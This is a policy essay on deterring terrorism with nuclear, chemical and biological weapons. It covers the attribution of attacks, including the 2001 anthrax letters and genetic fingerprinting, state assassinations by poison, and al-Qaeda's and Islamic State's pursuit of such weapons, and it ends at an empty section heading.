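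Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to the other main sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and so says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. This uncertainty is not evidence of a bomb programme. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants.

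*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had already said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Trump suggested on 12 November that he did not need a deal. If Iran decided to leave the NPT, it would have to give three months' notice, during which its enemies could attack again.

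## Identifying the attacker, and why states rarely arm terrorists with these weapons

If a terrorist group set off a bomb made from the Iranian uranium that inspectors can no longer account for, the victim would have to decide whom to punish. Iran's leaders might have handed the uranium over, a guard might have sold it, or, as far as the victim knew, it might have come from another country. Deterrence by punishment works only if a potential attacker expects someone to work out who was responsible.

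### From an explosion or an outbreak to an accusation

Investigators first have to recognise that an attack has happened. They then have to trace the material, link it to a person or a government, and convince others that they are right. Nuclear attacks are the easiest to attribute and biological attacks the hardest.

| Step | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an attack | Immediate | Fast for nerve agents, but chlorine can look like an industrial accident | Days or weeks, and it can look like a natural outbreak |
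| Tracing the material | Isotopes | Impurities | Genomes |
| Linking it to someone | A few dozen countries at most have the material | Many governments and companies have the ingredients | Many laboratories may hold the same strain, which may also occur in nature |
| Convincing others | The IAEA has records of most civilian material | The OPCW can test samples but can name perpetrators only in Syria | No permanent inspectorate exists |

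People exposed to a disease fall ill days later, often in different places, and their doctors may notice nothing odd. More than six years after COVID-19 appeared, its origin is still in dispute, as Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) note in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. To trace an outbreak's origin, they write, investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease spread, and reference material for comparison. Detectives want to preserve the samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them so that others can develop treatments.

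Tracing always requires something to compare the sample with. International investigators matched impurities in the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 to an ingredient from Syria's stockpile. They could do this only because Assad had handed that stockpile over three years earlier.

Even a perfect match identifies only the source of the material, and the attacker may have come from somewhere else. Identifying the attacker usually takes evidence from informants, intercepted messages and police work, which governments are reluctant to publish. Governments may also have lost the public's trust. In August 2013 the British parliament voted against joining strikes on Syria over Ghouta, and several members cited the false claims about Iraq's weapons ten years earlier. The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged attack, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues this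 power has been used only three times, always over chemical weapons.

### The argument against handing over a bomb

The Bush administration justified invading Iraq partly by the fear that Saddam Hussein would secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) argued that no leader would have a good reason to do this. A leader who didn't care about retaliation could attack directly, and would not need to trust terrorists with such an important job. A leader who did care would hand over a bomb only if he was confident of remaining anonymous, and Lieber and Press thought he could not be confident of that.

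Lieber and Press had no nuclear terrorist attacks to study, so they used a database of ordinary ones. Their sample included more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. The database lists an attacker for only 40 to 45 percent of them, according to *Article Review 25*, Leah's (2013) scholarly review of their article. The share rose with the number of deaths, from 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people to 73 percent for those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press's (2013) summary of their article, reports that investigators identified the attackers in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people on the territory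 of the United States and its major allies.

They explain the pattern by arguing that the more people an attack kills, the more money, spies and diplomatic pressure the victim devotes to finding out who did it, and that a nuclear attack would prompt an unprecedented search.

The victim would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. A sponsor would want a competent group that it had trusted for years, but other governments usually know about such relationships. The two scholars' International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, says it is implausible that Pakistan would entrust its future to Hezbollah, or that Iran would entrust its survival to the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Most groups had only one or two sponsors. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

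The argument would hold with a figure far below 97 percent. In the first section's invented example, a secure regime would attack only if the chance of identification and punishment fell below 4 percent. Suppose the victim has a 97 percent chance of identifying the group, and then an even chance of tracing the bomb to its sponsor. The sponsor's risk is 0.97 × 0.5, or about 49 percent, which is about twelve times the 4 percent threshold.

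### How far the figures carry over

Because the sample is only thirty-seven attacks, the true rate could be as low as about 86 percent by the usual statistical margin, though a rate that low would barely weaken the argument. A more serious problem is that the database takes the attacker's name from news reports, many of which repeat a group's own claim, and a group shielding its sponsor would have a reason not to claim responsibility. Press replies that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

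The percentages also measure only how often an attack was traced to a group, not how often it was traced to a sponsor. Two older cases suggest that tracing a sponsor takes longer. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988 and killed 270 people, investigators at first suspected a Palestinian group working for Iran. They charged two Libyan agents almost three years later, and Libya's punishment was sanctions. In 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia. American prosecutors took five years to accuse militants backed by Iran, and the United States never retaliated with military force. The destruction of a city would prompt a far bigger investigation and far more anger, but a leader thinking of arming terrorists could still find some reassurance in these cases.

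Lieber and Press doubt that lingering uncertainty would protect a sponsor. They ask whether Israel, bombed by Hezbollah, would spare Iran for lack of final proof. It probably wouldn't, which makes the threat of retaliation more believable. But a victim willing to act on suspicion may also punish a government that wasn't involved, and a third party could try to provoke that. If Iran expects to be blamed for any bomb Hezbollah uses, it has less to gain by refusing to supply one, though it also has a strong reason to keep Hezbollah from getting one elsewhere.

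The number of states that might be suspected of supplying a nuclear weapon to terrorists has grown since 2013. The United States again designated North Korea a state sponsor of terrorism in 2017, and Iran has since produced enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched the material further. The list of nuclear suspects is still short, at three, but the list for chemical and biological weapons never was, so the argument is much weaker for those weapons.

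Lieber and Press conclude that leaders will not give terrorists nuclear weapons "if leaders understand these facts", but some leaders may not understand them. Saddam Hussein surrounded himself with people who were afraid to give him bad news, and such a ruler might believe an official who promised that he would not be identified. A reader of the summary suggested that a government could also blame a rogue branch of its security forces. Press replied by imagining an adviser proposing this to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the adviser would be hanged.

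Press is surely right about an attack that destroyed Tel Aviv. But Pakistan did something similar when it blamed A. Q. Khan alone for selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Washington, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, accepted this explanation, but nobody had died in that case. Leah uses Khan's case to make a different point, that a terrorist group might get its material from an individual rather than a state.

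States also have reasons besides fear of identification to keep these weapons to themselves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks the statistics mostly confirm something obvious, since no sane government would give a nuclear weapon to people it doesn't control. The group might use it on the wrong target or threaten its sponsor with it. Leah adds that a state can regulate a client's power far more easily by supplying ordinary weapons. Either explanation would account for Syria's behavior, since it armed Hezbollah for decades while holding a large stock of sarin, and there is no confirmed case of it passing any on.

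### Handing a weapon over and letting one be stolen

*Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) distinguishes transfer, in which a government sells or gives terrorists a weapon, from leakage, in which someone steals a weapon or the material for one. Terrorists might also build their own bomb, but they would still need material from a state. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Litwak counts 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft the more likely route. It put the world's stock of highly enriched uranium in 2013 at roughly 1.39 million kilograms.

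A threat of punishment can prevent a transfer because a government has to decide to make one. Theft happens without the government's consent, so the threat can at most frighten it into guarding its weapons better.

Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the United States has said it will hold any state that helps terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable". The phrase is vague on purpose. Litwak wanted Washington to tell North Korea plainly that a deliberate transfer could lead to a conventional war to remove its government. He was more cautious about Pakistan, where militants might steal a weapon against the government's wishes.

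If Pakistan's generals expect the United States to attack them after a theft, they have a strong reason to improve security. But they also have a reason to refuse American help, which would reveal where the weapons are, and to keep quiet if one goes missing. Their warning might be the only chance to recover the weapon in time. In 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation between two Taliban leaders in Pakistan that seemed to show that the group had "nuclear devices". The report proved unfounded, but it alarmed Washington, and in such a crisis an honest answer from Pakistan would be more useful than a threat. Litwak concludes that governments can manage this tension between punishment and denial but can't resolve it.

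### When states do their own poisoning

A government that wants to kill deniably can send its own agents instead of arming terrorists. In September 1978 somebody jabbed Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident who worked for the BBC, in the leg near Waterloo Bridge in London. He died four days later, and doctors found a tiny pellet that had probably contained ricin. Suspicion fell on the Bulgarian secret service and the KGB, but nobody has stood trial.

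In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought it was a television prank. Malaysia expelled North Korea's ambassador, and North Korea barred Malaysians from leaving North Korea. To get them back, Malaysia released Kim's body and let North Koreans wanted for questioning go home. The United States later added sanctions on North Korea.

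In March 2018 Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. He and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to espionage, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain's defence laboratory identified the nerve agent but could not determine where it came from, so the government's accusation against Russia relied on intelligence, and later on camera footage and travel records. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok agent.

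These attacks killed very few people, yet other governments blamed North Korea and Russia within weeks. When the poison is rare and the victim is an obvious enemy of a state, those two facts can narrow the list of suspects as effectively as a large investigation. The attackers were therefore likely to be identified, but the punishment was small enough for a determined government to accept, consisting of expelled diplomats and a few more sanctions.

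The low death tolls may not fully explain the mild response. Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, and in 1978 Bulgaria was a Soviet ally. No government was going to bomb any of them over a murder, and it isn't certain how much further the countries attacked would have gone after a hundred deaths. British officials said that the perfume bottle had contained enough poison to kill thousands of people. That many could have died only if the poison had reached them all, but the agents who threw the bottle away evidently didn't worry much about bystanders.

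### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, a week after al-Qaeda's attacks, and the notes inside ended with "Allah is great".

Many people suspected that a foreign government was behind the anthrax letters. *Anthrax Evidence Points to State Sponsor* (Matsumoto, 2001), an ABC News report of 16 October, described the suspicions of Richard Spertzel, who had led the UN's biological weapons inspectors in Iraq. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions* disagreed because they thought the powder was too crude to have come from a top foreign programme. An FBI investigator told the newspaper that a disgruntled American, Afghanistan, Russia or Iraq could be responsible. President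 Bush publicly suspected al-Qaeda, although HeraldNet's *Anthrax from within?* reported that American intelligence had found no link between the letters and any known foreign terrorist group. If the FBI's eventual conclusion is right, retaliation in those first weeks would have hit the wrong target.

All five of the dead had the Ames strain of anthrax, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Other laboratories later received it. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes more than 10,000 interviews on six continents and over 1,000 possible suspects. One of them was Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at Fort Detrick with access to the strain. He was innocent, but he lived under suspicion for years after his name became public in August 2002.

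A new genetic method cleared Hatfill. When scientists grew the spores from the letters, some colonies looked unusual and had distinctive mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of the mutations and used them on samples of the Ames strain it had collected from laboratories around the world. In 2007 it concluded that the spores descended from a flask labelled RMR-1029. The army scientist Bruce Ivins had created and looked after the flask, and Hatfill had never had access to it.

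Investigators then used alibis, laboratory records and emails to rule out everyone else with access to the flask. They also found that Ivins had worked unusual hours in his laboratory just before each mailing and had a habit of posting packages under false names. He took an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone, according to its *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*.

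The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in RMR-1029 but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, and the FBI had not studied this possibility rigorously. Imprecise instructions to laboratories for preparing samples also weakened the comparisons. The reviewers could not estimate how much skill the attacker needed, or whether the work took days or months. Late in their study, they learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some of these samples gave inconsistent evidence of DNA from the Ames strain, and the reviewers wanted a fuller investigation.

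The review did not cover the rest of the evidence or take a position on whether Ivins was guilty. The case against him is stronger than the genetics alone because it also includes access, opportunity and odd behaviour, but it never went before a jury. David Relman, the review's vice chair, said in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that newer DNA sequencing could have strengthened or weakened the link to the flask.

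This case fits Lieber and Press's argument badly. They expect intelligence to be the main way of identifying an attacker, but a man acting alone sends no messages to intercept, and here laboratory science narrowed the search. A state-sponsored attack would involve more people, any of whom might talk. The letters are therefore better evidence that a lone insider can hide for years than that a government could. Still, even the United States took about six years to find the flask, and after that long few governments would start a war over five deaths.

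### Tracing engineered organisms

The anthrax in the letters was not genetically engineered, so software that looks for signs of engineering would not have found Ivins. It could help identify who altered an organism, because geneticists' habits, such as preferring certain pieces of DNA and certain ways of joining them, leave patterns that a computer can learn. Some laboratories also add a watermark to their work.

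In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system correctly identified the source laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use as tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call such genetic fingerprints "readily identifiable", but that overstates the reliability of a method that was wrong almost one time in five. The method is accurate enough to help investigators decide which laboratory to visit first, but not to justify bombing a country.

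The error rate would probably be higher in a real attack. The software can only name laboratories whose work was in its training data. If there were a 60 percent chance that the responsible laboratory was among them, the system would be right only 0.6 × 0.819, or about 49 percent, of the time. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public datasets. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that the datasets would have to be 10 to 100 times larger to cover them, and somebody would have to guard the expanded datasets closely. A secret weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to contribute samples. A careful attacker might also imitate another laboratory's habits, and nobody yet knows whether AI will make this easier.

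IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid for much of the early work through a programme called FELIX, short for Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators. FELIX showed that matching an organism to its makers can work in principle, but the government has not turned it into a service investigators can rely on in a crisis. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to fund such a service. They also found that the United States has no national system for combining genetic data with police and intelligence records, and that its access to foreign samples has been shrinking since it left the World Health Organization. In 2025 the federal government withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including money for the laboratories that would be the first to detect an unusual outbreak.

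Lieber and Press urged officials to stop disparaging America's ability to identify attackers, because this encourages enemies to think they could get away with an attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree that publicising this ability would help deter attacks, yet they published a detailed list of its weaknesses. They had little choice if they wanted Congress to pay for improvements, and a foreign intelligence service could have worked out most of the list from public budgets.

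A government planning a secret biological attack would also have to trust everyone involved not to reveal it. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet programme without any DNA evidence, though the programme had by then been running for more than fifteen years.

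## Armed groups with supporters, territory or political aims

If governments refuse to supply terrorists with a weapon, they can still try to steal or make one. Whether they would want to use it depends on what they are fighting for. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Miller writes in *Catastrophe Update* that the Irish Republican Army, the Basque group ETA and the other well-known groups of the time had never killed in large numbers. In 1985 Jenkins still thought that killing many people with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups' purposes (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

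A group whose members are willing to die for it can still hold back from using mass-casualty weapons, because its leaders usually want it to survive and achieve its aims. For that they need recruits, money and somewhere to live. Jenkins, in *The New Age of Terrorism*, listed what had restrained older groups: a sense of morality, their self-image, and worries about splitting the group, alienating supporters or provoking a crackdown.

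By 2006, when he wrote that chapter, Jenkins had revised his claim to say that many terrorists now wanted many deaths as well as a large audience. He thought that long, brutal wars had driven the more squeamish members out of terrorist groups, that groups had to kill more people to get into the news, and that ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political agendas. The worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001.

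That growth has not continued. The worst attacks since 2001, including Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets in 2014 and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023, each killed between one and two thousand people. Jenkins also noted that even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether they could accept Muslim deaths and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good. Such groups may still have a limit, even if it is much higher than the IRA's was.

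The limit can also depend on the weapon. Ismail Abu Shanab, a leader of Hamas, said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching, although Hamas was sending suicide bombers onto Israeli buses. Israeli officials claimed that some of Hamas's bombs contained rat poison, so the rule may not have been strict.

### Whom to threaten, and with what

Most researchers on the subject disagree with President Bush's 2006 statement that nobody could deter terrorists. Like Morgan, they consider how to deter people who have more to lose than the fighters.

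Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, treated al-Qaeda as a system that included financiers, clerics, sympathisers and friendly governments as well as leaders and bombers. They doubted that anyone could deter the fanatics but thought that other members might be open to influence. A rich donor, for example, may care a great deal about his fortune and freedom. Davis and Jenkins also wanted the United States to threaten force against any state or group that helped terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction.

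*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) proposes deterring armed groups by threatening their political aims. Its main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which wanted self-government for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The United States could help the group by supporting peace talks or harm it by listing it as a terrorist organisation, so the group had a reason to keep its distance from al-Qaeda. It signed a peace agreement in 2014, and in 2019 its chairman became head of an autonomous regional government. This approach works only if a government is willing to grant part of what the group wants. No American president could have offered al-Qaeda such a concession, but depriving al-Qaeda of local allies would also have weakened it.

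In *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012), Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel added the option of threatening things that terrorists value besides their own lives, such as their families' property. They also wanted governments to make individual attacks likely to fail and to convince terrorists that even successful attacks would not achieve their political goals.

Threatening families punishes people who have done nothing, and it may win the group new supporters. Israel's demolitions of Palestinian suicide bombers' homes provide some evidence about the effects. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015), found that suicide attacks fell immediately after these demolitions, though the effect faded. Attacks rose when the army demolished houses because of their location, regardless of what the owners had done. This fits Schelling's point about assurance, because a family that expects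 to lose its house either way has less reason to restrain a son.

The political scientist Alex Wilner proposed "deterrence by delegitimisation", which means attacking a group's claim that its violence is justified. Sin (2024) explains in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that this threatens the group's standing among people whose support it needs. Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to care about that standing. In 2005 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, for brutality that was alienating Muslims. After Zarqawi's men killed about 60 people in Amman that November, most of them Muslims, residents of his home town called for his death. In 2007 an early al-Qaeda ideologue known as Dr Fadl renounced much of the group's violence, and Zawahiri wrote a long reply. Al-Qaeda could easily dismiss what Dr Fadl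 wrote because he was in an Egyptian prison at the time.

Enemies can also deter an armed group by threatening the territory it holds. Israel heavily bombed Hezbollah's stronghold in southern Beirut in 2006, and an Israeli general later said Israel would do the same to any village from which Hezbollah fired. The border stayed mostly quiet after the 2006 war until October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing in support of Hamas. Israel's threat may have helped deter Hezbollah during that period, but the group also spent several of those years fighting in Syria, which may also explain its restraint.

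A group may also depend on a government for shelter. Syria hosted Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdish militant group PKK, until 1998, when Turkey massed troops on the border and Syria expelled him. But a host government can be too weak to expel a group, or may rely on it, as the Taliban relied on al-Qaeda.

### Al-Qaeda's weapons

Al-Qaeda is a useful test of these ideas because it wanted mass-casualty weapons for years and had shown it was willing to kill thousands of people. Dass describes several separate projects in *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Bin Laden supervised attempts, beginning in Sudan around 1993, to buy nuclear material or a complete weapon. Zawahiri took charge of an anthrax project that started in 1999. Instructors at Afghan training camps chose their own projects and experimented with poisons on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, but they needed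 the leaders' approval for an attack.

None of this produced a mass-casualty weapon. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who met bin Laden, said the group's nuclear material could not cause a nuclear explosion. Accounts differ on whether the anthrax project obtained a dangerous strain. Dass writes that the American invasion ended the project before the scientists had one, while Terrorism Monitor's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda’s Lack of a CBRN Attack* cites an American commission's finding that the group had at least small quantities of one. By 2017 the University of Maryland had recorded 48 CBRN incidents involving al-Qaeda, most commonly plots, but no successful attack.

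Al-Qaeda's leaders often described the weapons as a deterrent. On 8 November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda might reply with chemical and nuclear weapons if the United States used them first, according to Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. He added, "We have the weapons as deterrent." American aircraft had already been bombing Afghanistan for a month, and the bombing continued after the interview. Bin Laden almost certainly had no nuclear weapon. Aimen Dean, who worked on al-Qaeda's poisons and later spied on it for Britain, says that the group deliberately spread false rumours about warheads.

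Bin Laden made six statements about these weapons between 1998 and 2002. Dass counts two that called them a deterrent and three that defended their use as retribution. The difference between deterrence and retribution mattered less for al-Qaeda than it might have for a state, because al-Qaeda held that the United States was already killing Muslims in large numbers and so could describe almost any attack on Americans as a reply.

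Bin Laden was more cautious in private. Dass quotes Bergen's judgement that bin Laden was wary of using such weapons because of how it would look to the media and ordinary Muslims, not because he thought it was wrong. A letter that American forces found in his house after killing him in 2011 supports this, since it urged colleagues to study the political and media reaction before using poison. Other leaders opposed these weapons altogether, but Zawahiri seems to have been more willing than bin Laden to use them.

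In May 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, published a fatwa that allowed Muslims to use weapons of mass destruction against Americans. He relied mainly on reciprocity, the rule that Muslims may treat an enemy as the enemy has treated them. He also repeated an estimate that the United States had killed nearly ten million Muslims, which made the permission almost unlimited. According to Terrorism Monitor, bin Laden had asked for the ruling.

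Dass concludes that the fatwa removed any religious constraint, but it could do so only for people who accepted al-Fahd's authority. If bin Laden did ask for it, he presumably thought some of his supporters needed convincing. Saudi Arabia arrested al-Fahd, and that November he withdrew his rulings on television. The retraction had little lasting effect. An Islamic State suspect had a copy of the fatwa on his laptop in 2014, and al-Fahd declared his support for Islamic State the following year.

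### The New York subway plot

Al-Qaeda reportedly called off a chemical attack that was nearly ready. Yusuf al-Ayeri, who led its Saudi branch, planned to release poison gas on the New York subway. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Zawahiri cancelled the plan early in 2003, about 45 days before the attack was due, saying that al-Qaeda had "something better in mind". On this account the CIA learned of the plot only afterwards, so the police had not stopped it.

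This is the best evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders chose not to use a chemical weapon, but it does not suggest that they cared much about the victims. Terrorism Monitor suggests that Zawahiri wanted a worthier successor to the attacks of 11 September, and that killing only dozens of people would have made al-Qaeda look weak. Zawahiri may instead have doubted that the device would work, or not wanted to embarrass al-Qaeda's supporters, and given an explanation that sounded more ambitious.

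Most of the story comes from intelligence officials who spoke to Suskind and from the memoirs of George Tenet, then the CIA's director. Nobody has published a record of what al-Qaeda's leaders said to each other. Leaders who cancel an attack because it is too small might well approve a larger one, so this restraint would disappear if the group acquired a better weapon.

### Disruption or restraint

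Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability to attack, but that the United States and its allies stopped it by destroying laboratories, arresting plotters, and killing leaders and specialists. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who mainly credits American intelligence for the absence of another al-Qaeda attack on the United States. His career gives him an obvious reason to think so, but the invasion of Afghanistan did end al-Qaeda's anthrax project.

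Harmouch fears that al-Qaeda now has safe havens again while American intelligence watches it less closely. She supports this with a series of publications:

- In September 2022 al-Qaeda released a book by the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri, once Zawahiri's deputy, who wanted jihadists to acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to place young followers in good universities.
- Two months later it published guidance by its late intelligence chief on avoiding detection.
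- In June 2023 Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in its Yemeni branch, added a chapter on weapons of mass destruction to an earlier book.
- In July 2023 Saif al-Adel, its de facto leader, wrote that only possession of such weapons could deter America, Europe and Russia, and that using them would depend on what the enemy did.
- In June 2025 al-Qosi said that preparations for an attack larger than that of 11 September were continuing slowly.

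The publications are good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders still want these weapons, or want people to think so, but poor evidence that the group is close to having any. Al-Masri claimed "significant strides" in nuclear research, but groups have good reason to boast, and al-Qaeda had spread false rumours of this kind before. Harmouch says direct evidence of biological or chemical weapons work remains limited. She also accepts that the anthrax project had not produced a usable weapon by 2001, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that lack of ability was not the problem.

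Terrorism Monitor, by contrast, concluded in 2007 that disruption alone did not seem to explain why al-Qaeda had not used an unconventional weapon, since the group had carried out deadly bombings in Spain, Britain, Indonesia and elsewhere despite the arrests. It suggested that al-Qaeda's leaders may have feared that such an attack would bring American troops into the part of Pakistan where they were hiding.

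Neither half of this argument is very strong. Bombs are much easier to make than biological weapons, and arresting a few scientists can end a weapons project without affecting the bomb-makers. In August 2006 British police broke up an al-Qaeda plot to destroy several airliners bound for North America, which could have killed well over a thousand people. A group that feared an invasion of Pakistan would probably not have approved that plot. For the argument to hold, the fear would have to apply only to unconventional weapons, and there is no direct evidence of that.

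However, the attacks of 11 September are not good evidence that al-Qaeda ignores threats. Bin Laden apparently expected a limited response, because the United States had replied to earlier bombings with cruise missiles or not at all. His associate Abu al-Walid al-Masri later called him a catastrophic leader for this misjudgment. In the decision rule from the first section, bin Laden underestimated L, the loss from punishment, so he never had to decide whether to attack despite a threat he believed.

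Disruption and concern for supporters could both have been real without mattering equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful mass-casualty attack is worth 100 to a group, which has a 0.3 chance of carrying one out, giving an expected value of 30. Extra punishment would reduce that by only 18 on average, because governments are already hunting the group. Angry supporters would withdraw money and shelter, reducing it by another 30, to −18. If the supporters didn't mind, the attack would be worth 12, and the group would still prefer an ordinary bombing worth 15.

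If the chance of success rises to 0.6, the attack is worth 12 with angry supporters and 42 without them. The supporters' opinion, which made no difference before, now decides whether the attack happens. Al-Qaeda's leaders may have sincerely worried about ordinary Muslims, and technical difficulty may still have been enough to stop them. On the available evidence, difficulty and disruption are probably the main reasons there has been no attack. Supporters' opinion would matter much more to a group with a working weapon.

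### Groups that used gas

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka from the 1970s until 2009. In June 1990 they were short of conventional weapons, so they attacked an army camp at East Kiran with chlorine from a nearby paper mill. The gas injured more than 60 soldiers, but some drifted back towards the Tigers. Bruce Hoffman described the battle in *The First Non-State Use of a Chemical Weapon in Warfare* (2009).

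The Tigers did not make chlorine a regular weapon, although it was available and their fighters carried cyanide capsules in case of capture. They later acquired artillery, which was more reliable. They also depended on money from Tamils in Canada, Britain and other countries, and they wanted foreign governments to recognise a Tamil state. Repeated gas attacks would have endangered both. It is unclear how much these concerns restrained them, because they also assassinated the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991, which badly damaged their support in India, where they had many sympathisers. The danger of gas drifting back onto their own fighters and the availability of better weapons may be enough to explain their decision.

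Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became Islamic State, set off a series of chlorine bombs between October 2006 and June 2007. Many were in areas where Sunni Arabs, the people it claimed to defend, had turned against it. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions, not the chlorine, caused all the deaths. American troops killed or captured many of those responsible.

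Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. By Dass's count, it had carried out 76 chemical attacks by July 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Of the 76, 28 used chlorine, 17 used mustard agent, and 31 used an unknown chemical. At its height the group had tens of thousands of fighters, taxed millions of people, and employed specialists from Saddam Hussein's old weapons programme. CTC Sentinel notes that its mustard agent was still much weaker than what armies used in the First World War. Suleiman al-Afari, a government geologist who took charge of production because he was afraid of losing his job, said the aim was to frighten enemy troops, and he did not believe the weapons were ever very dangerous.

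Territory did not restrain Islamic State the way DFI International expected it to restrain governments. It gave the group something to lose, but also laboratories and workers. The group also needed goodwill less, because it could tax people who hated it. Most of the soldiers it gassed were Kurds or Shiites, whose opinion did not concern it. Yet Islamic State hardly mentioned its chemical weapons, though it publicized its beheadings. Dass thinks its leaders may not have fully supported the programme, or that it may have been the work of a few enthusiasts.

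Islamic State may also have had little reason to hold back because its enemies were already trying to destroy it, as with the falling regime in the first section's table. American air strikes began in August 2014, and the following month President Obama said the goal was to "degrade and ultimately destroy" the group. Islamic State's leaders could not have believed that the coalition would leave them alone if they gave up chlorine, although Sin reviews the idea that a state can deter a group from acquiring CBRN weapons while fighting to defeat it.

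The timing partly fits this explanation. Most of the chemical attacks came after the air strikes began, and mustard agent appeared only in the second half of 2015. But Islamic State needed time to develop mustard agent, and its predecessor had used chlorine while also under attack. The group was never at peace while it was capable of chemical attacks, so nobody can compare how it behaved at peace with how it behaved under attack.

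The Tamil Tigers' final months are the best reason not to rely too much on this explanation. Early in 2009 the Sri Lankan army had trapped them on a small strip of coast and clearly intended to destroy them. There is no sign that they used gas again, apart from unconfirmed accusations by the army late in the war. But they still hoped that protests by Tamils abroad would persuade foreign governments to impose a ceasefire, so they had something to lose until almost the end. Islamic State had no such hope, but Dass records no chemical attacks on the battlefield after it lost Mosul in July 2017, although it held some territory until March 2019. By then it had lost its main laboratories, so a group that has nothing left to fear from using a weapon may also be unable to make one.

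### Criminals and publicity

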